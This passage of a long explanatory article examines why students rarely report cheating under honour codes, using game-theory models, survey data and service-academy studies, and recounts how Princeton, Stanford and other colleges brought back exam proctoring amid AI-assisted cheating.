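They trace the collapse to how rare cheating becomes. In a mathematical version of the game in which everybody punishes, cheating is worthwhile only when *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. A cheater gains 3 points while the others lose 1 each, which puts him 4 ahead, but the punishment he can expect sets him back by 169 × *S* relative to them. The few remaining acts of cheating are so well hidden that hardly anyone notices when a witness lets one pass. A silent witness keeps the 2 points she would lose by punishing, but risks a 9-point punishment from each of the 18 other players, an average loss of 162 × *S*. Silence is therefore the better choice once *S* is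 below about 1.2%. Vengefulness then declines, boldness returns and the norm collapses. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance while nobody is cheating, because it then makes no difference to anyone's score.

The long-run result alone needn't worry a college much, because even a century-old honour code is far short of a million generations. A second result is more damaging to the case for honour codes, because it shows the norm collapsing quickly under milder punishment. In Axelrod's version, a player could in theory lose 3,078 points in a round for keeping quiet. Galan and Izquierdo cut to a tenth the points that players lose for punishing a silent witness and for being punished as one. They consider this version more realistic, because people may grumble at someone who arrives late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who failed to complain about it.

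Raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm then held in almost every run. Players cheated a little more, so there were more chances to catch silent witnesses, and players stayed vengeful. If anything similar happens at colleges, an honour code could be weakest after a long period with little cheating, when few students have ever had to decide whether to report someone.

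But another replication, *The evolution of metanorms* (Prietula and Conway, 2009), reports results that generally support Axelrod's. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last unless the same people were willing to punish both cheaters and silent witnesses, because players could follow the norm and leave the enforcement to others. Prietula and Conway, however, found that this link wasn't necessary.

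Axelrod's argument supports only a limited claim, that punishing silence can sustain a norm if other people can see the silence and the penalty is heavy. An honour code has one advantage that his players lacked, since a student court can impose the penalty with little burden on any single student. But the court still has to learn that a witness saw the cheating, and usually only the witness knows. The student who chaired Middlebury's honour code committee told The Middlebury Campus that she couldn't say what the punishment for not reporting was, because such cases were uncommon and nobody could know when a student had failed to report.

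Colleges that forbid students to stay silent about cheating rarely punish those who do. The service academies use the word "toleration" for knowing about a violation and letting it pass. Malmstrom and Mullin write in *Dishonesty and cheating in a Federal Service Academy* that each of the main academies handles 120 to 140 honour cases a year, but that the Air Force Academy investigates no more than two for toleration. Merhar, Fash and Kuncel (2025) report in *Navigating the Toleration Clause* that a 1996 study of 335 colleges could not identify any that had such a rule and enforced it.

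### What students say they would do

In a 1999 survey, McCabe asked students what they would do if they saw somebody cheating on a major test, and what they would do if the cheater was a friend. These are the national results from Kansas State University's report.

| Response (% of students) | Another student, code | Another student, no code | A friend, code | A friend, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
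| Report the cheater | 30 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Ask the cheater to confess | 17 | 6 | 23 | 10 |
| Express disapproval informally | 14 | 21 | 50 | 56 |
| Mention it to other students | 21 | 33 | 3 | 7 |
| Ignore it | 16 | 26 | 16 | 23 |

Students at colleges with honour codes were more than twice as likely to say they would report a cheater. But whether the cheater was a friend made a bigger difference than whether the college had a code. At code colleges, willingness to report fell from 30% to 6% when the cheater was a friend. (A Princeton poll three years earlier, described in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (1996), found a similar gap.)

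Few students said they would do nothing. About three-quarters of those at code colleges said they would tell a friend off or ask the friend to confess. Such responses could deter cheating without appearing in a court's records, so a low rate of reporting doesn't prove that students tolerate cheating. But people easily imagine having an awkward conversation that they would actually avoid.

In an experiment by Yachison and colleagues, students saw another student cheat on an exam. Only 9% reported it without being asked, but 63% did when the experimenter asked directly about the incident. Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2021), in *Students' Reasoning About Whether to Report When Others Cheat*, cite this result and add that students reported less often when they were working with the cheater and more often when the experimenter graded them against the cheater. Grading on a curve therefore gives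 witnesses a personal reason to report, although it also gives students a reason to cheat.

### What cadets did

The service academies provide self-reported evidence of what people did. In the survey of graduates that Carrell and colleagues used to estimate how cheating spreads, 14.3% said they had reported an honour violation and 28.7% said they had tolerated one. Some had done both, so the same person may report one cheater and tolerate another.

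Malmstrom and Mullin give a much higher figure for toleration, over 50%, from 2,464 graduates in what appears to be the same series of surveys. The roughly 400 additional graduates could not have raised the figure from 28.7% to 50% even if all of them had tolerated a violation, so the researchers must have counted toleration differently. By either count, toleration was more common than reporting.

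One study surveyed 747 cadets who left the Air Force Academy without graduating between 2002 and 2011. Over 62% had tolerated a violation and under 9% had reported one. A third said they had wanted to report somebody but hadn't. At least 78 cadets admitted tolerating violations but denied ever breaking the code, even though the code forbids toleration. They seem to have accepted the rules against lying, stealing and cheating but not the rule against tolerating those acts in others.

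Cadets who leave early might be unusually bitter about the honour system. They valued honour slightly less than graduates did (5.7 compared with 6.1 on a seven-point scale), but only about 3% were leaving because of an honour violation. The figures also cover every kind of dishonesty, including trivial lies, so they probably overstate how often cadets ignored cheating in exams.

Malmstrom and Mullin conclude that tolerating other people's dishonesty is the main cause of a cadet's own dishonesty. The two were strongly correlated, but a cadet's cheating could just as well explain why he doesn't report others. A cadet who cheats is more likely to know other cheaters and has good reason not to draw the honour board's attention to them.

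### Does a duty to report reduce cheating?

Carrell and colleagues found more reporting at academies with less cheating. Among graduates of three academies who had known of suspected cheating, those from the two with less cheating were 9 to 35 percentage points more likely to have reported it than those from the third. The gap depended on the academy and the statistical adjustments, and the smallest differences could be due to chance. Graduates of the two academies were also 16 to 59 points less likely to have tolerated the suspected cheating.

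Reporting may deter cheating, which would explain why more cadets reported somebody at the academies with less cheating. But where cheating is rare, a witness is also less likely to have cheated herself or to think of it as normal, so low cheating could lead to more reporting. Commanders who take honour seriously could also both reduce cheating and encourage reporting. Opportunity alone can't explain the pattern, because cadets at an academy with more cheating have more chances to report somebody, yet fewer of them did. Three academies are too few to decide between the other explanations.

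Carrell and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that cheating spreads because students become more tolerant of it, not because honour boards are too busy to deal with it. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, since cadets may stop reporting once they see that the board can't cope.

The comparison also can't show whether a formal duty to report matters. According to *DOD Service Academies* (1995), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, West Point and the Air Force Academy make it an honour offence to tolerate another student's violation. The Naval Academy does not, and lets midshipmen counsel each other instead. Carrell and colleagues disguised the academies' names, so readers can't tell whether the Naval Academy had the most cheating.

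In *Dishonesty in academic environments*, McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield (2001) found that stronger requirements to report cheating generally went with more reporting and less cheating, but that a campus's overall culture of integrity seemed to matter more. McCabe had earlier supported mandatory reporting as a deterrent. Colleges with a strong culture may also be the most willing to adopt a strict rule, in which case the culture could explain even the modest link between stronger requirements and less cheating.

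Virginia's honour code once described a student who ignored an offence as an accomplice and "equally guilty". In 1979 the Honor Committee voted to soften this clause, which it later removed because nobody could enforce it. Some students feared that unreported cheaters would flourish. Merhar and colleagues write that reports dropped at first but then recovered. The number of reports also depends on how much cheating there is, so the comparison can't isolate the clause's effect, but it suggests that the clause had done little to make students report each other. In 2005 the faculty senate unanimously recommended bringing it back, but the students declined.

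A duty to report might even make a cheating scandal bigger. After a large scandal at West Point in 1976, a commission led by the former astronaut Frank Borman argued that unenforceable clauses weaken an honour system and that scandals begin with toleration of cheating. A cadet who keeps quiet once has already broken the code. If he later reports the same cheater, he may have to explain why he didn't do so before, so the rule could give him a reason to stay silent for good. Some students told government investigators that they would rather pretend they had seen nothing than risk a charge of failing to report.

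### Why witnesses keep quiet

Students don't seem to stay silent mainly because they don't care about cheating. Waltzer and colleagues interviewed 141 students at a large public university without an honour code. Asked whether they would report someone they knew was cheating or plagiarising, 48% said no, 11% said yes and 40% said it would depend. In a second study, 103 students answered separately about plagiarism and other cheating, and in 55% of cases they said they should report it but wouldn't. Only one of these students said they didn't care enough about cheating to report it.

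The most common objection in the interviews, given by 35%, was that reporting was not the student's job. Students also worried about what would happen to the cheater and to themselves. The second study tested how much such concerns mattered by varying the situation. In general, 28% would report. Only 11% would if it meant filling in paperwork and attending hearings, but 79% would report someone who had plagiarised from them. Students were also less willing to report when the offence was minor or they weren't sure what had happened. This roughly fits second-order free riding, since people report when they gain personally and hold back when reporting takes up their time.

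Loyalty is the other strong influence, judging by the gap between friends and other students in McCabe's survey. It can't be the whole explanation, because 70% of students at code colleges would not report even a cheater who wasn't described as a friend. Students who report cheating also risk being disliked, even by people who think they did the right thing. *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior* (Trevino and Victor, 1992) found in two studies of imagined cases that people rated someone who reported a peer as highly ethical but unlikeable.

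Severe penalties probably discourage reporting, but less than students say. Jacoby, Melton and colleagues report in *Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices of Honor at the University of Virginia* (2014) that 56.5% of 531 survey respondents said the severe consequences would probably deter them from reporting. Expulsion was still the usual penalty after a trial at Virginia. Yet the students in Waltzer and colleagues' research were just as reluctant at a university without Virginia's penalty. Severity may matter most when a witness is unsure what she saw. A student who notices a neighbour glancing sideways may be willing to report it if a mistake would lead only to a warning, but not if it would lead to expulsion.

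Most students at the university that Waltzer and colleagues studied did not say they would report cheating, even though the university allowed anonymous reports, which would seem to spare them the social consequences. Many knew little about the procedure, so some may not have realised that they could stay anonymous. Anonymity also makes a case harder to prove, because a court can't question an unnamed witness. In a small class, the accused may still guess who reported them from who was sitting close enough to see.

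In 1990, long before social media, government auditors surveyed 527 Naval Academy midshipmen and found that about 95% had not reported a peer for an honour violation. Social media therefore can't be the root of the problem, but it can make exposure worse, since an accusation that once ended a few friendships can now spread across the whole campus.

### Is the duty fair?

Critics of the duty to report say it makes students do the staff's work. A professor who leaves the room during an exam saves time, but a student who sees a friend cheat then has to choose between the friend and the rules. Jessica Holmes, an economist at Middlebury, told the student newspaper that supervision would reduce both cheating and the pressure on students to report each other. The chair of the honour code committee said that asking students to police exams forced them to break the code, because everyone she had spoken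 to refused to tell on a classmate.

The penalty for silence can also be disproportionate. The Virginia Military Institute counts tolerating another student's honour violation as a violation itself and expels anyone found guilty of one, so a student who says nothing can face the same punishment as the student who cheated.

Another objection to compulsory reporting is that it harms students' moral judgement. Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, thought that forcing students to turn in their friends might erode their respect for ethical standards. Merhar and colleagues cite studies in which cadets became more tolerant of violations over their four years, and in which students with more developed moral reasoning were often unwilling to report. Defenders can answer that watching others get away with violations for four years would also make cadets more tolerant, and that students who reason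 well about morality can use that skill to make excuses for not reporting.

The argument for requiring students to report cheating is that their privileges under an honour code depend on somebody enforcing the rules. If staff leave the exam room and no student will speak up, the code makes cheating easier. A student who enjoys this trust but won't help protect it leaves the burden to her more conscientious classmates. In line with this view, Emory University's code describes acquiescence in misconduct as "not a neutral act".

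The duty to report may also protect reporters, because a student who can say that the rules left her no choice may seem less of an informer than one who volunteered. Trevino and Victor tested a version of this idea and found only mixed support. They predicted that people would judge reporters more kindly, and be readier to report, when reporting was part of their role. Lyons and Bowling (2017), in *On the effectiveness of peer reporting policies*, found that workplace reporting policies had an effect, but that it varied with the target of the misconduct.

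I think the argument from self-government justifies asking students to do something about cheating, but not punishing everyone who fails to report it. Many students already accept this weaker duty. Hamilton College requires witnesses to take appropriate action, which can be as little as tapping a pencil on the desk during an exam. In 2006 Duke replaced its obligation to report with an "obligation to act", and Borman's commission had recommended a similar choice for West Point thirty years earlier. The legal profession instead expects lawyers to report colleagues only for serious violations, the kind it must vigorously try to prevent.

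A duty to act is easier for a witness to fulfil than a duty to report, so more students may comply, and a tap on the desk can stop someone who is about to cheat for the first time. It is much less effective against a determined cheater. Five classmates in five different courses may each warn him privately, and because none of them tells the court, each will think it was his first offence.

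## Why did Princeton and Stanford bring back exam supervision?

Princeton and Stanford brought staff back into the exam room because both had relied on students to report cheating, and students hardly ever did. At Princeton, AI chatbots and small devices made this long-standing problem urgent. Stanford's dispute over supervision began earlier, with a committee discussing it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

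### Princeton changes one line

On 13 April 2026 Michael Gordin, the dean of the college, proposed that staff supervise every in-class exam. Jarrett and Gordin write that students and professors had been asking for this for several years, and more often in the previous six months, because they believed cheating in exams had become widespread. Gordin didn't estimate how many students cheated, but he argued that the honour system could no longer catch those who did.

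AI tools had made it much easier to gain an unfair advantage, and a student could use them on a device so small that classmates would struggle to notice. Those who did notice were afraid that other students would shame them or spread their personal details on social media. Many reports to the Honor Committee were therefore anonymous and hard to follow up, even when the whole campus was talking about a case. In-class exams had also become more important, because professors had replaced many take-home exams with them since the pandemic, especially since late 2022.

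The change was small. The Honor Committee's constitution doesn't mention supervision. The ban on it was a rule the faculty had imposed on itself, and they replaced it with "In-class exams shall be supervised by instructional staff." The old rules already required a proctor for any student who took an exam apart from the class, because no classmate would be there to report a violation. Gordin applied much the same reasoning to a full exam room where no student would report a violation.

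Students still sign the pledge, have a duty to report cheating, and run the court. Proctors watch without interfering, write down anything suspicious and report it to the Honor Committee, which weighs their evidence by the same standards as any other witness's. Unlike students, proctors have to give their names when they report, according to *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code*, an Inside Higher Ed article reposted by AACRAO. Gordin hoped an extra witness would help the committee clear innocent students and identify guilty ones.

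The faculty approved the proposal on 11 May with one vote against (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*), and it took effect on 1 July. Students were much more divided. Isaac Bernstein, who chaired the student government's academics committee, surveyed 806 of them that spring and found 50.1% in favour of supervision and 44.9% against. Even a random sample of that size could show a five-point lead by chance if students were evenly split.

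But opinion had moved a long way since 1977, when the student newspaper polled 553 randomly chosen undergraduates. Of these, 93% preferred the honour system and 5% wanted professors to supervise (*Testing the Honor System*, Princeton Alumni Weekly).

### What Princeton's seniors admit

The same newspaper has surveyed each graduating class since 2022. The Daily Princetonian (2023) found that 25.4% of seniors admitted cheating on an assignment or exam, down from 36% in the class before. The Daily Princetonian (2024) also reported on ChatGPT use where a course had banned it. Later figures are in The Daily Princetonian's *Senior Survey 2025* (2025) and, most recently, The Daily Princetonian (2026).

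| Class | Admitted cheating (%) | Knew of a violation and didn't report it (%) | Reported a peer (%) | Used AI when banned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 25.4 | 33.6 | 0.9 | – |
| 2024 | 28.8 | 42 | 0 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 29.9 | 44.6 | 0.4 | 27.7 |
| 2026 | 24.8 | 46.8 | Under 1 | 27 (arts and sciences), 46 (engineering) |

Admitted cheating has not risen since AI chatbots arrived. The class with the highest rate graduated before ChatGPT existed, and the class with the lowest rate could use ChatGPT for nearly all of its four years.

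Some students, however, don't seem to count banned AI use as cheating. In 2026 at least 27% of seniors in each degree programme said they had used AI when it was not allowed, yet only 24.8% of the whole class admitted cheating. Unless different students answered the two questions, some AI users must have said they hadn't cheated. Cheating may therefore have risen by the university's definition even though it stayed level by the students' own.

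Almost no seniors reported a violation in any year. About 501 answered in 2025, and two of them (0.4%) had reported somebody, while more than 220 had known of a violation and kept quiet. The share who kept quiet is therefore practically the same as the share who knew, so its rise from 33.6% to 46.8% shows that more seniors knew of somebody who had cheated, not that they became less willing to report. Perhaps students talk openly about using AI, or perhaps more of them cheat and fewer admit it.

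None of these figures is limited to the in-class exams that staff now supervise. Two older polls did cover exams. In 1977, 12% admitted a violation, though for some the violation may have been failing to report cheating. In 1996, only 2% admitted cheating and 7% had seen it and not reported it, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Those polls included students in all years, many of whom had sat few exams, so they would give lower figures than a survey of seniors even if students' behaviour had not changed.

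The Honor Committee's own records cover only in-class exams, and they include only cases that somebody reported. The Princeton University Honor Committee's *Aggregate Statistics, 2015-2019* (2020) lists 118 reports over five academic years, 20 of them about phones. Eight of those 20 reached a hearing, and the committee found four students responsible.

IS Times' *Princeton Ends 133-Year-Old Tradition as Data Shows AI Cheating Cases Increase* gives later figures. They probably cover only forbidden materials, the category that includes AI, because the totals are far too low for all offences. The committee received 33 reports in the five years to spring 2020 and 33 in the next five, but hearings rose from 13 to 24 and findings of responsibility from seven to 16. If AI made cheating more common, classmates either didn't see the increase or didn't report it, as Gordin suspected. The reports they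 did make seem to have come with better evidence. In September 2026, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* described a further rise in cases involving AI.

### Stanford's three-year detour

Students wrote Stanford's honour code in 1921, and the faculty agreed to show its confidence in them by staying out of exams. By 2018 students had almost stopped enforcing it. A committee of students and staff counted the violations reported over three academic years, and The Stanford Daily's *The Faculty Senate’s motion to permit proctoring next academic year, explained* (2023) gives the results.

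| Academic year | Violations reported | Reported by students |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 136 | 2 |
| 2019–20 | 191 | 0 |
| 2020–21 (remote teaching) | 393 | 0 |

The committee had asked other universities about their codes, and found that most honour cases at Princeton still came from student reports. So Princeton's situation differed from Stanford's, even though only a handful of Princeton's seniors had ever reported anyone.

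Stanford's professors could also cite a recent scandal. In 2022 the instructors of an algorithms course gave 465 students a 48-hour take-home midterm, which turned out harder than they had intended. After hearing that many students had broken the rules, they offered to let anyone withdraw their exam without further penalty. About 30% did, or roughly 140 people. In an anonymous poll afterwards, some students blamed the instructors for setting an exam that made cheating so tempting, and some described struggling to follow the rules while knowing that classmates were cheating. Moses Charikar, who taught the course, said he worried most about students whose conscience had stopped them from cheating.

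The committee proposed a multi-year study of exam supervision. On 25 April 2023 the Undergraduate Senate rejected it, and one of its members explained that students wanted the faculty to trust them. Two days later the mathematician Richard Taylor asked the Faculty Senate to use its own authority to permit supervision from that autumn. A vice provost called his motion the "nuclear option", but it passed by 21 votes to 12, according to Stanford Report's *Faculty Senate approves changes to Honor Code, Judicial Charter*.

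Taylor's rule would allow supervision in any course whose instructor wanted it, but it would lapse if the undergraduates accepted the study, a limited trial. They accepted it in May. David Palumbo-Liu, a professor of comparative literature, said the faculty had blackmailed the students.

The revised code also ended the duty to report cheating, according to Stanford Report's *Faculty Senate hears report on proctoring pilot, academic integrity issues* (2025). Only exams in the trial were supervised, and it grew from seven courses in spring 2024 to 28 a year later. Most Stanford exams in those years therefore had no supervisor and no students with a duty to report. This could have shown how much effect the duty had on cheating, but past reports were so rare that the university had no reliable figures for comparison. The group running the trial instead used surveys before and after exams.

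On 23 April 2026, Stanford's Faculty Senate voted unanimously to permit supervision everywhere, after both student legislatures had agreed. According to Stanford Report's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), the group told the senators that instructors said supervision had made standards clearer and left students less frustrated, and that one student said it felt "more of a fair level playing field". These comments favour supervision but don't show that it reduced cheating.

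Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who co-chaired the group, told the Senate that the old system placed an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. Students had come to her upset after an exam because they had seen somebody cheat. She told The Stanford Daily that she could do nothing because students in a large class often didn't know the cheater's name or were uncomfortable acting as a witness (*Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program*, 2026).

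The new rule took effect on 1 September. Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring* stresses that instructors may supervise exams but don't have to, whereas Princeton requires supervision in every in-class exam. Under a universal rule, no class can take supervision as a judgement on its students. Stanford partly avoids that impression by recommending that all sections of a course follow the same practice.

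### Colleges that followed, and some that didn't

Oberlin College in Ohio had run an honour code since 1930. Its earlier charter had professors rely on "peer accountability" instead of proctoring. In May 2026 the faculty voted to end the ban on proctoring, and under the college's *Significant Policy Revisions Summary* (2026), each instructor decides whether to proctor. Dartmouth had made a similar change in June 2024.

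Caltech was also moving towards exam supervision, though more slowly. In 2023 Stanford's committee found that Caltech instructors still didn't supervise exams, but that the institute had gradually retreated from a policy that "strongly discouraged" it.

Middlebury supervises only some of its exams. Its economics department decided in 2014 to supervise its own, after the student survey in which 35% admitted breaking the honour code. A proposal to extend supervision to the whole college failed in December 2025, so most exams remain unsupervised more than a decade after the survey.

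Randolph College in Virginia has also kept unsupervised exams, but lets students choose to take a test in a supervised room. Holly Tatum, a psychologist there who studies academic integrity, told Inside Higher Ed that many students like the supervised room because nobody can accuse them of cheating there. She thought fear of being accused of using AI might be making it more popular. The option protects honest students without forcing supervision on anyone, but if most of them choose it, taking a test unsupervised may start to look suspicious.

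Haverford College in Pennsylvania avoids much of the problem by setting few exams. Its code dates from 1897, and students last updated it in autumn 2025. In WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*, a recent English graduate says he "never really had exams" and completed final projects in his own time. That suits a small college with a strong code, but students can most easily use a chatbot to do their work when they complete it alone over several weeks.

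### What AI changed

Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs academic integrity at the University of California, San Diego, told Inside Higher Ed that students now seldom hire someone to sit their tests, because AI is cheaper and faster. If students are replacing old methods with AI, banned AI use can rise sharply while the share who cheat stays the same, which would fit the Princeton surveys. The change still matters to an honour code, because a student who cheats alone with AI has no accomplice who might confess.

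AI has also made in-person exams more important. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, regrets that grades now have to depend far more on timed tests and much less on homework. Stanford University (2026) recommends moving important assessments into supervised rooms wherever possible. Take-home exams, which relied most on trusting students, have become the hardest kind to defend. As in-person exams count for more of the grade, students have more to gain by cheating on them.

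Uncertainty about the rules is another problem. Stanford students often understood the rules differently from their teachers, and said they wanted clearer guidance on what each course allowed, especially for AI. An honour pledge does little to stop students from asking a chatbot if they don't think that counts as cheating.

The integrity committee at Williams College in Massachusetts recorded 25 violations in each of two academic years, then 55 in the next autumn term alone, most of them involving AI, according to The Williams Record's *Honor code violations increase sharply following changes to Committee on Academic Integrity*. The college had just changed how the committee worked, so some of the increase may reflect better enforcement.

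Supervision doesn't remove these difficulties. Stanford now tells students to switch off their phones and watches and put them in a bag. Students who wear prescription smart glasses must bring an ordinary pair. Bertram Gallant calls proctoring a "medium-security" measure. She thinks that one proctor can check identities and watch for devices in a class of 30, but that a hall of 600 needs many more.

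### Did a few cheaters start it?

The two universities' histories are compatible with several explanations, and each accounts for some facts better than others.

| Explanation | Facts it explains | Facts it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| A minority tipped the norm | Honest students feel they must cheat to keep up | Admitted cheating at Princeton has not risen since 2022 |
| Technology made cheating easier for everyone | Banned AI use rose, and several colleges changed their rules within two years | Stanford and Middlebury were already worried about cheating before ChatGPT |
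| Reporting failed first | Students made two of 720 reports at Stanford | Princeton's code remained popular for decades although students were reluctant to report |
| Cheating was always common | Many students admitted it before ChatGPT | Princeton students went from rejecting supervision to being split over it |

Debra Satz, a Stanford dean, came closest to giving the first explanation in 2023, when she described "an unraveling of a culture" in which students who don't want to cheat feel that everybody else does. Poehlmann's students, who had to either cheat to keep up or report their friends, sound like conditional cheaters. But people who would have cheated anyway also say that everyone does it. Neither university has identified a small group that cheated first and led the rest to cheat.

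The algorithms midterm is the best candidate for a collapse of this kind, since almost a third of the class withdrew and some students knew that others were cheating. But all 465 students had the same unexpectedly hard exam and 48 unsupervised hours, so many of them could have decided to collaborate without following anyone's example. To tell whether the cheating spread or students decided independently, the instructors would have needed to know when each student started cheating and whether those who started later had heard about the others.

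Admitted cheating at Princeton neither jumped nor stayed high while AI was spreading, as it should have if a minority of cheaters had changed the norm in that period. Admissions could have missed a jump, though, because some students may not regard AI use as cheating. The norm could also have collapsed before 2022, but in that case AI didn't trigger the collapse.

Technology explains the timing better. Dartmouth, Stanford, Princeton and Oberlin all dropped their bans on exam supervision between 2024 and 2026, and separate communities would be unlikely to tip in the same two years unless something affected them all. Colleges do copy each other, and Princeton and Oberlin voted within weeks of Stanford, but Princeton's students and professors had been asking for the change well before then. Technology could also make tipping easier. If a phone lowers the risk of being caught, a student who used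 to hold back until a third of the class was cheating might start when a tenth is, and the same few cheaters could then draw in many more people.

Students were reluctant to report cheating long before any of this. In the 1977 poll, only 30% of Princeton students said without qualification that they would report a stranger, and 10% said they would definitely report a close friend. A member of the Honor Committee said he knew of cheating that witnesses hadn't reported. Neil Rudenstine, the dean of the college, stressed how serious the duty to report was, but he thought the system could still work if about half of students would report and a large majority didn't cheat. His argument makes sense when several students can see the cheating, since only one of them has to report it, but it fails once they can't see it.

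This suggests that Princeton's system could survive students' reluctance to report cheating as long as cheaters worried about being seen. When small devices removed much of that worry, the reluctance to report left the system without another safeguard. Stanford's system had already failed by 2018, without AI, because students had almost stopped reporting each other. Both cases are stronger evidence that enforcement broke down than that a minority corrupted everyone else.

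Cheating was probably also more common in the past than people at these universities believed. In 1977, 12% of Princeton students admitted a violation, but 57% thought cheating was "pretty rare" and 5% thought it was fairly frequent. By 2026, nearly half of the seniors knew of a violation. Students' confidence in each other seems to have changed much more than the amount of cheating they admit to, and that change alone can make them stop supporting a system that asks them to trust each other.

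### The trust that supervision might end

Objectors argue that an honour code works because staff trust students, and that supervision removes students' reason to deserve that trust. In Princeton's poll, nearly as many respondents opposed supervision as supported it. Gordin reported that opponents thought students should behave honourably and that students and faculty should trust each other. One alumnus, Randy Evans, wrote to the alumni magazine that the new rule implied "we expect Princeton students to cheat and perjure themselves". Another, James Wright, remembered a small surge of pride each time he signed the pledge in the 1950s, and expected both the pride and the trust to fade.

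This is partly a claim about behaviour. Some students may hold back from cheating because they don't want to betray a professor who trusts them, and they might feel less bound by that trust if a proctor were present. Gabriella Safran, a professor of Jewish studies and Slavic languages, told Stanford's senators that she had studied abroad in places where students saw teachers as opponents. She said strict supervision there hadn't stopped cheating, which had become "an art form". Princeton had adopted its honour code to end similar "sly warfare" between professors and students.

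But there is little evidence that trusting students makes them honest. In the Chinese classroom experiments, telling students they were taking a "trust exam" made little difference. A tradition of more than a century may have more influence than a line in a booklet, but Princeton's had failed to make students trust one another. Honest students gain little from a professor's trust if they think their classmates are abusing it. Supervision may restore some of students' trust in each other, even though it shows less trust in them.

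Stanford's undergraduates added that proctors might watch Black and brown students more closely. Taylor acknowledged the risk but didn't see why staff would be more biased than classmates. None of the universities that Stanford's committee consulted described such bias, though they may not have looked for it. Stanford's training for proctors now covers the problem. A supervisor's prejudice could do more harm than a classmate's, because a court may give a professor's word more weight than a student's, even if its rules treat all witnesses alike.

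Other critics would rather change the exams. Peter Turchi, a Princeton graduate who became a professor of aerospace engineering, gave his large classes open-book exams so that nobody gained by hiding notes. But a chatbot can solve many exam problems, so an exam that allowed chatbots too would no longer test whether students could solve the problems unaided. Murphy Sewall, who taught at public universities for 40 years, blamed the pressure that very able students put on each other. If he is right, supervision will not remove the motive for cheating.

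The Oberlin Review's *What Is To Be Done* (2026) quotes a student's objection that ending the ban makes the college "resemble everywhere else". Supervision would then have a drawback even if it reduced cheating, because some students chose these colleges for the experience of being trusted. That experience may be hard to bring back. Students in Stanford's physics courses already expected a proctor at exams before the trial had ended, and by autumn 2029 hardly any Princeton undergraduate will remember an exam without one.

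## What could move a community back to honesty?

The best evidence is for supervision. In a German field experiment and an American science course, copying between neighbours almost disappeared once staff watched more closely. Colleges can also expel persistent cheaters, make cheating less rewarding, or try to convince students that their classmates are honest. These remedies affect unconditional and conditional cheaters differently.

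| What the remedy changes | Example | Unconditional cheaters | Conditional cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unconditional cheaters | Expulsion | Leave | Stop only if too few others still cheat |
| Gain from cheating | Several versions of an exam | Stop if the gain gets small enough | Stop sooner, because others are stopping too |
| Chance of being caught | Proctors | Stop if the risk gets high enough | Stop sooner, because others are stopping too |
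| Beliefs about classmates | A published survey | Carry on | Stop if they now think few enough others cheat |

### More proctors and random seats

Cagala and colleagues, who found that German students copied more after signing a declaration, also tested closer monitoring in the same field experiment. Under ordinary monitoring, at least 7.7% of the pairs sitting side by side copied, and pairs of weaker students copied more than others. Close monitoring eliminated the copying. It must therefore have stopped even the students who would have copied regardless of what their classmates did, whom a change in beliefs about their classmates could not have stopped.

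In *Catching Cheating Students*, the economists Levitt and Lin (2015) describe a science course with 242 students at a leading American university. Only one teaching assistant supervised the third midterm, in a nearly full room, and a student told the assistant that a classmate seemed to be cheating. The professor emailed the class that cheating was morally wrong and asked for confessions. A second witness came forward, but no cheaters confessed, even after the professor threatened to call in the two economists.

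He then carried out the threat. At the final exam, students chose their seats as usual, and staff recorded the choices before moving everyone to a random seat. Four proctors watched the room, and each student got one of two versions of the exam, which had the same questions in different orders.

On the midterm, neighbours gave the same wrong answer to about 3.4 questions, compared with 2.3 for other pairs. On the final, neighbours shared only 0.1 more wrong answers than other pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. The same was true of students who had chosen to sit together before the staff separated them. If studying together had caused the matching answers on the midterm, those pairs should still have shared more wrong answers on the final. Levitt and Lin conclude that at least 10% of the class cheated on the midterm, and that perhaps four students did on the final.

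The staff changed the seats, the proctors and the papers at the same time, so the results can't show which change mattered most. The students also knew that their professor was looking for cheats. Levitt told The Harvard Crimson (2015) he hoped people would see "how easy it is to prevent cheating on exams if you try". But both studies looked for answers copied from a neighbour, so they would have missed a student who read answers off a phone.

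Punishing the cheaters proved harder than finding them. The professor gave the dean's office the names of the 12 students most strongly suspected of cheating, and four confessed before their hearing. Under pressure from parents, the office cancelled the investigation the day before the student court was to meet. The professor then withheld the students' grades until the next semester, which disqualified them from scholarships, and none of them complained.

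Supervision may also have to be permanent. In the class of 100 students, the five unconditional cheaters could cheat again at the first unsupervised exam and gradually lead the others back to cheating.

### Warnings and mass expulsions

In Dench and Joyce's trial, cheating fell sharply only once students learned that staff had caught them. According to Georgia Tech's summary, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the emails and how much from friends passing on the news. If the news spread, it could also have deterred students who hadn't been caught. Dench and Joyce looked for such peer effects but couldn't separate them from students' own tendency to cheat.

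An opinion piece, City Journal's *How to Fix the Cheating Crisis*, proposes that leading universities expel 10, 50 or even 100 students to restore deterrence. It argues that colleges can make punishment harsher more easily than they can make it faster or more certain. That may be true in principle, but harsh penalties can discourage witnesses from reporting and juries from convicting. Removing cheaters also reduces cheating less than one might expect, since conditional cheaters may keep each other cheating. Researchers can't test these effects by expelling students at random.

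City Journal's suggestion of adding judges for a while is more promising. The hypothetical court could hear 12 cases a year, and each conviction lost a student 6 points on the scale used for the two-student exam. With 600 cheaters a year, the court would need to hear more than 50 cases to keep the expected penalty above 0.5, the level at which honesty becomes the better choice even among cheaters. Once fewer than 144 students cheated, 12 hearings would be enough again. A temporary increase in enforcement could therefore have a lasting effect, but only where the court is short of time and not, as at Stanford, short of reports from students.

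### Exams that reward cheating less

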